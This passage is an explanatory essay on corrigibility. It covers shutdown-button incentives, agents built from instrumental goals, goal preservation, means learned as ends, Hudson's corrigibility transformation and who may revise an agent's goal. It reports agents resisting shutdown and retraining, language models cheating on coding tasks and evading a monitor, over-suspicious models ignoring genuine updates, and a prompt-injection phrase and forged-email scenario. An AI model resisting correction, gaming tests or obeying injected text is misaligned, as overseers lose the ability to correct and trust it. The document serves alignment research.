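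Soares and colleagues therefore examine a reward that adjusts itself so that the agent always expects the same reward from shutting down as from continuing. In effect, the agent then judges each action by what would follow if nobody pressed the shutdown button. This creates two new faults. The first is that the agent won't give up even a tiny amount of reward to make its sub-agents obey shutdown commands, because their obedience helps only if somebody presses the button.

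The other fault is that the agent arranges its own shutdown after bad luck, as though this prevented the bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, it expects 5. But if it builds a device that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10.

Even the first property is hard to specify. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building would keep parts of the agent running for days. A robot carrying a tray of glasses poses the same problem on a smaller scale. None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all five requirements.

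### An agent made only of instrumental goals

An agent wants an instrumental goal for the sake of something else, and a terminal goal for its own sake. Every subgoal in the lunch example is instrumental. In 2025, some alignment researchers argued that instrumental goals already have much of what corrigibility requires, and that it might be possible to build a whole mind out of them.

In their example, a baker wants one chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. Once the cake is done, the baker wouldn't mind if the oven melted. But the kitchen has no cocoa powder, so the baker has to go out for some, and must be much more careful on this errand because breaking the eggs or ruining the oven in the rush would spoil the cake. The errand also becomes unnecessary if a neighbour brings cocoa, just as a relativised goal may lapse when its reason becomes false. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are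 almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* treats the skill of completing one step without spoiling a later one as a basic part of thinking.

In the argument's next example, the baker works in a restaurant, where the cake is one order among many and the terminal goal is the restaurant's success. Nobody knows what the next customers will order, so the baker should avoid using up ingredients or damaging tools that might be needed for any dish. Other cooks work there too, so the baker should put the eggs back where the others will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every dish. A baker whose terminal goal is to bake the cake might seize them all, whereas one who bakes it for the restaurant leaves them available and may even wipe down a counter for another cook.

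The last step is to remove the restaurant's success as the top-level goal. If most goals in the world need the same few resources, an agent could try to keep those resources available to everyone, whatever their terminal goals are. It would treat all its own goals as the baker treats getting cocoa, as subgoals it can drop, and would therefore be easy to redirect.

The critics' most serious objection is that nobody is in charge of such an agent. The cooks cooperate because they all serve one restaurant, which has an owner. An agent without a terminal goal would have no reason to respect people with different aims, and could fill the world with batteries and computers because these are useful for almost anything. The proposers replied that the agent would build them only in ways that didn't obstruct other people's plans and that left the results easy for others to use. But one critic pointed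 out that a cook's good habits don't keep the kitchen habitable for cockroaches, so the reply doesn't settle whose plans count.

Another objection is that a strict rule against interference would paralyse the agent, since nearly every action makes somebody's plans a little harder, while a loose rule would leave gaps for it to exploit. A corrigible agent can avoid this by asking the person it works for when an action looks unusually hard to undo, but this agent has nobody to ask. The proposers answered that they didn't expect strict rules. Resources could have something like prices, so that the agent could use counter space if its use was worth more than the inconvenience to others. The critic who raised the problem largely accepted this, but thought that some prices, such as the price of a damaged reputation, would be too hard to calculate. In those situations, the agent would have to be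 cautious and consider each case separately.

Conflict is also a difficulty, because an agent can't leave its resources available to everyone if an opponent wants to drain them. And if an agent becomes far more powerful than everyone else, it no longer needs their cooperation, which removes one practical reason to leave room for their goals.

It is also unclear what an agent with only instrumental goals would be trying to achieve. One suggestion was to arrange the goals in a loop, so that the agent pursues A to achieve B and B to achieve A, but this would make cancellation harder. If an agent earns money to rent a kitchen and rents the kitchen to earn money, each goal is recorded as the reason for the other. Neither record lapses, so the agent could keep both goals long after everyone else had stopped wanting either.

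The argument describes well how an agent should pursue a subgoal in relation to the goals around it. It is a much weaker plan for the top of the hierarchy, because the baker behaves well on the errand out of a desire for the cake, which is the parent goal.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Suppose two assistants both handle subgoals perfectly. The first assistant's topmost goal is to do what the organiser wants, and the second's is to serve as many lunches as possible.

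| Change | Wants what the organiser wants | Wants to serve lunches |
|---|---|---|
| The canteen supplies the food | Drops the caterer | Drops the caterer |
| The caterer can't deliver | Finds another | Finds another |
| The organiser moves the meeting to video | Drops the lunch | Has a reason to continue with the lunch |
| The developer wants to replace the topmost goal | Has a reason to resist | Has a reason to resist |

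The first two rows don't distinguish the assistants, however often a tester repeats them. The third does, but the first assistant passes it because "lunch in person" was only a subgoal for it. In the fourth row, both have the incentive that Soares and colleagues describe. An agent can usually achieve its current goal better if it keeps pursuing it, so it has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, even if it knows that its makers intended a different one.

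Being good at dropping subgoals could even help an agent resist correction. If its plan for avoiding correction stops working, the agent will abandon it and switch to a better one.

For a language-model agent, the user's task is probably not the topmost goal. The model has learned a general tendency to follow instructions, and carrying out "arrange an in-person lunch" is one instance of it. The benchmarks that revise a user's request therefore mostly test changes to lower-level goals, and their scores are weak evidence about how a model would respond to retraining. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, cites growing experimental evidence that language models may resist being updated or shut down.

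A designer might try to solve the problem by permanently making "do what the organiser wants" the top goal. When the organiser's wishes change, the goal stays the same, so the agent has nothing to resist. Supporters argue that language models already understand instructions and manipulation well enough to be useful, and that developers can refine the goal while the agent is still weak. Critics reply that the first version of the goal will contain mistakes, and that the agent may follow instructions in general while ignoring the one that would correct those mistakes. For example, an agent that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible might try to obtain a constant stream of easy ones.

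### Which parts of corrigibility a designer can write into a goal

The online essay *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that only the second of the five properties, that the agent doesn't try to prevent its own shutdown, is unusually hard to obtain. It calls this property "anti-natural", meaning that a designer can't easily express it by ranking possible outcomes from best to worst. An agent that ranks outcomes will favour whatever leads to the best one, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown if shutdown would prevent that outcome.

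On this view, the first property follows from the second once people have a working way to request a shutdown. The third concerns usefulness and may go too far, because people might want an agent to ask for correction when it notices a fault in itself. The fifth only states that the agent has some goal.

The fourth property, that new agents should also be corrigible, matters most for hierarchical agents. According to the essay, creating an uncontrollable agent is terrible because, like starting a nuclear war, it does enormous damage that nobody can undo. A designer can give an agent a goal that ranks outcomes by damage and reversibility, and the agent would then avoid both actions. In the lunch example, the assistant can prefer outcomes in which the catering sub-agent stops when told, so being able to stop it helps the assistant get what it wants.

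This explains why a system can cancel all of its sub-agents while its top-level agent resists correction. It also suggests a remedy for one fault of the self-adjusting reward, which made the agent act as if nobody would ever press the button and so put no value on obedient sub-agents. If the normal goal ranks outcomes with uncontrollable sub-agents as bad, the agent will avoid them even under that assumption.

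The remedy depends on a good measure of damage and reversibility, and according to the essay, no such measure is ready to use. One reader asked how anyone could tell from the state of the world in 100 years whether the agent had manipulated somebody in 2032. The author answered that the agent would need to avoid drastic effects only for a limited time, while people used it to develop a fully aligned successor. That answer reduces the problem, but the designer still has to define "drastic" so that it includes saying a few carefully chosen words to a programmer.

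### Whether rational agents protect their goals

The argument so far assumes that a rational agent has a reason to keep its topmost goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They agree that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that giving the goal up is irrational.

Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she no longer cares about the wall and does nothing for it. On Southan and colleagues' account, she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time, because she worked towards the goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

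A critic objects that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that this requires her to keep wanting it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and accept that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of the means to its goal. They make an exception when the means is keeping the goal, because the agent will no longer have the goal when the failure occurs. The critic answers that rejecting a necessary means is itself irrational, whether or not the failure comes later.

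Part of the disagreement is about what instrumental rationality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses the view that it requires only coherence. An agent that intends an end but not the means it believes necessary can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end or giving up the belief. One objection to this view is that these three responses don't seem equally rational. If dropping the end is always acceptable, Marian has done nothing wrong, but the view also gives her no reason to prefer painting the wall.

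How an agent scores its options matters more to designers. Participants in the discussion of the paper compare agents that make paperclips. Suppose such an agent can take one of two actions. Both produce 10 paperclips today, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. On each of the next nine days, the agent makes 10 paperclips or 10 cakes, depending on its goal.

| How the agent scores an action | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes |
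|---|---|---|
| By today's output | 10 | 10 |
| By ten days' output, using today's goal | 100 | 10 |
| By ten days' output, using each day's own goal | 100 | 100 |

The agent in the second row protects its goal. The other two are indifferent, though the one in the third row would prefer to switch if it could choose a goal that was easier to achieve. Southan and colleagues argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goal, but they say their argument doesn't predict what any agent will do. Even if they are right, an agent that scores actions as in the second row will protect its goal. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Convergence?* that instrumental rationality biases agents towards preserving their desires, even when those desires are chosen at random.

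### When an agent learns a means as an end

The agents described so far keep track of which of their goals are subgoals. A trained agent may not make that distinction. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest earned the agent a reward and used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers changed the mazes so that keys outnumbered chests, the agent kept collecting keys even when it had more than it could use.

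Such an agent would appear to be pursuing a stale subgoal, but it would need a different remedy. If an assistant orders food for a meeting because it missed the organiser's message that everyone is joining from home, somebody can repeat the message. That won't remove the assistant's reason to order if training has taught it to pursue food orders for their own sake. A tester could distinguish the two cases by having the assistant state the current plan before it acts. If it correctly states that everyone is joining from home and still orders lunch, a better record of reasons won't fix the fault.

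Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a slight confusion of this kind can have severe effects. They distinguish a state's reward, which is what it is worth in itself, from its value, which also counts what the agent can expect to gain afterwards. Somebody who confuses the two gives the agent a faulty reward

```
r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V
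```

where r is the true reward, V is the value and β measures the degree of confusion. (Adding a constant to r̂ or multiplying it by a positive number makes no difference to which policy is best.)

The example has three states. The agent starts in a common state worth 0. On each step that it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an instrumental state worth −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the terminal goal, which is worth a large amount M, and then return to the common state.

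With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, each trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. The following figures show what happens with a confusion of 5%, if the common state's value is set to 0:

| | True reward | Value | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental state | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
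| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |
| *Average per step, making trips* | 0.97 | | 1.02 |
| *Average per step, staying in the instrumental state* | −1 | | 3.9 |

The instrumental state has a high value because it is one step from the terminal goal. The faulty reward gives the agent a little of that value at every step it stays there, even if it never moves on to the goal. With these numbers, a confusion of just over 2% is enough to make staying the better policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of confusion, staying is better once M is large enough and ε small enough.

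An agent can learn to confuse means with ends from the people who train it. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common training method asks people to compare short stretches of behaviour and assumes that they judge only the rewards within each stretch. If they also consider where each stretch leads, the method treats the value of that future as a reward for the states themselves. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this case, given unlimited data on single-step comparisons that link all the states, the method learns the value function instead of the reward function, up to a constant.

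In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Finishing the level ended the game, so the agent could collect the reward for finishing only once, but it kept receiving reward while it stayed on the ladder.

In both the game and the three-state example, the agent can seldom return to the states people really want, but it can easily remain in a promising state that is worth little in itself. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of confusion to be too strict for real systems. They suggest shutdown could go wrong in the same way. If people reward an agent for steps towards shutting down, it may stay on to repeat those steps.

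### A goal that accepts updates

Hudson proposes a method for converting almost any goal into a corrigible one. It starts from the paperclip agent that counts only today's output, which has no reason to protect its goal for later. Such an agent can't plan, however, so Hudson has it receive the long-term value of an action as an immediate reward. This restores its ability to plan, but also its incentive to protect the goal, because actions that do so have a high long-term value. The rest of the construction removes that incentive:

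1. Give the agent a free way to refuse updates. Every action a now has two versions, a₀, which refuses any update that arrives, and a₁, which accepts it.
2. Estimate Q(s, a₀), the long-term value of the refusing version under the original goal.
3. Pay the agent that amount for either version, as soon as it has chosen and before it acts.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for choosing the version that accepts.

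The new reward is therefore

```
R(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ · [1 if i = 1, otherwise 0]
```

and the agent gives no weight to later rewards. Suppose an agent can go straight to its target or first spend time blocking any update. These invented values use a bonus of 1:

| Action | Original goal, refuse | Original goal, accept | New goal, refuse | New goal, accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target | 10 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
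| Block updates first | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses updates, for a value of 10. If the designer forbids refusal, the best remaining choice is to block updates first, for a value of 8. Under the new goal, the agent goes straight to the target and accepts updates. It has no incentive to block them, because the reward already treats every action as if the agent had refused, and no incentive to provoke them, because it receives the bonus for choosing to accept, whether or not an update arrives.

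This also avoids the problem with the coin. The self-adjusting reward was based only on the cases in which nobody pressed the button, and a device could ensure that those were the lucky ones. Hudson's agent considers what would happen if it refused the request, in which case the coin would still show tails.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and performs the same as the original until somebody requests an update. No other corrigible goal performs better by the original goal's standard, if updates don't count as a loss. The agent has no incentive to resist when somebody interrupts an action halfway, or to tamper with its own goal, since it has already received its reward by then. An extended version covers sub-agents and successors by penalising the creation of any agent that isn't corrigible in the same sense.

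These results depend on several assumptions:

- The original goal must not itself place value on which goal the agent has. An agent that wants above all to remain as it is falls outside the proof.
- An action must have the same effects whichever of the two goals the agent holds. People may treat a corrigible agent differently, though Hudson expects this to work in its favour.
- Blocking an update must cost the agent something, or the new goal gives it no reason to avoid doing so.
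- The extended version needs a list of the actions that create uncorrectable agents, and Hudson leaves a full definition of such actions to later work.

The agent also estimates each action's value as if no update will ever take effect, so this method makes it accept corrections but not prepare for them. Suppose a lunch assistant had the topmost goal of serving an in-person lunch and knew that its developer would probably change this goal tomorrow. It would accept the change, but it might still place a non-refundable order today. If it treated the lunch as a subgoal, it would wait to order.

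Hudson tested the method on small grids with simple agents. In the first test, shutdown requests came with 90% probability when an agent crossed a certain tile. In the two settings where this tile was active, agents with the converted goal accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs, about as often as the requests came. Four other designs, including one that couldn't refuse, accepted shutdown in less than 10% of runs. When the tile was inactive, agents with the converted goal always reached their target.

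In the second test, agents collected fruit, and some unripe fruit triggered an update that made them pick only ripe fruit. In one setting, agents with the converted goal accepted 98% of updates, and agents with a large reward for being updated accepted 96%. But the agents rewarded for being updated often passed up ripe fruit to look for the fruit that triggered the update.

A third test used three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told them that they would be shut down if a monitor caught them planning to cheat. When the prompt gave them the ordinary goal of passing and told them that they could avoid shutdown, they did so 73% of the time. When it described the converted goal, they did so 1% of the time, but they still cheated in 92% of cases, about as often as with the ordinary goal. The method is meant to preserve the original goal, so it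 also preserves that goal's faults until somebody corrects them.

The language-model result is also the weakest evidence about topmost goals, because Hudson changed only the prompt. The models may have adopted the converted goal because they tend to follow prompts, and that tendency still ranked above the new goal. Training a language model on the converted reward would be a better test, which Hudson leaves to future work.

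### Who may revise a goal

An assistant that drops subgoals easily can also drop them for the wrong person. Suppose a stranger emails it to say that the lunch is cancelled. If it releases the room and cancels the food, 20 people will have no lunch, even though it responded promptly and cleaned up well.

Hudson's definition of corrigibility covers only updates sent through designated channels. The first grid test included a second tile whose shutdown requests didn't come through such a channel, and the agent was meant to disable that tile and accept requests from the other. Hudson also warns that a corrigible agent can be redirected from a goal that benefits many people to one that benefits a few. Somebody has to decide which channels count, who may use them and which changes each person may make.

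In the discussion of *Simplifying Corrigibility*, the author raises the instruction "Ignore previous instructions". An agent shouldn't start afresh whenever it reads those words, but it also shouldn't lock in its first instructions forever. A supporter of instruction-following agents replies that the designer must specify whose instructions count, and that the agent itself must not be on the list. For the lunch assistant, the list could look like this:

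| Source | What it may change |
|---|---|
| Organiser | The meeting, including whether it happens |
| Guest | That guest's own attendance and diet |
| Caterer | Nothing, but it can report that it can't deliver |
| Text on a web page | Nothing |

Checking who sent a command isn't enough, because a subgoal can also lapse when a belief behind it becomes false. Without claiming to be the organiser, the stranger could email the assistant that the canteen is supplying the food. The email contains no instruction, but if the assistant believes it, it no longer has a reason to order food. An agent that records its reasons well is more vulnerable to this than one that ignores them, since each recorded belief gives an outsider another way to cancel the subgoal. The assistant should therefore record where each belief came from, and check with the canteen before acting on the email.

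How carefully the assistant should verify a message depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as with the last check before placing an order. If a cancellation seems doubtful, the assistant can suspend the order while it waits for the organiser to confirm, because suspending an order is easier to undo than cancelling it. Too much suspicion is also a fault, and the reasoning models that doubted genuine updates and kept working on the old problem would have failed the organiser too.

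More people can be given permission to stop an agent than to redirect it. Anyone in the corridor should be able to stop a robot that is about to hit them, but a passer-by shouldn't be able to send it to another building. This works when stopping is safe and somebody can restart the robot quickly. It works less well for the lunch, because a false stop that lasts past the caterer's deadline has the same effect as a cancellation.

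A tester can check for both errors by sending the same message once from the organiser's account and once from a stranger's. The assistant should drop the food order only in the first case. The test should also include a message from the stranger asking to be added to the list of people who may revise the goal. If the assistant can edit that list at a stranger's request, none of the other restrictions will hold.
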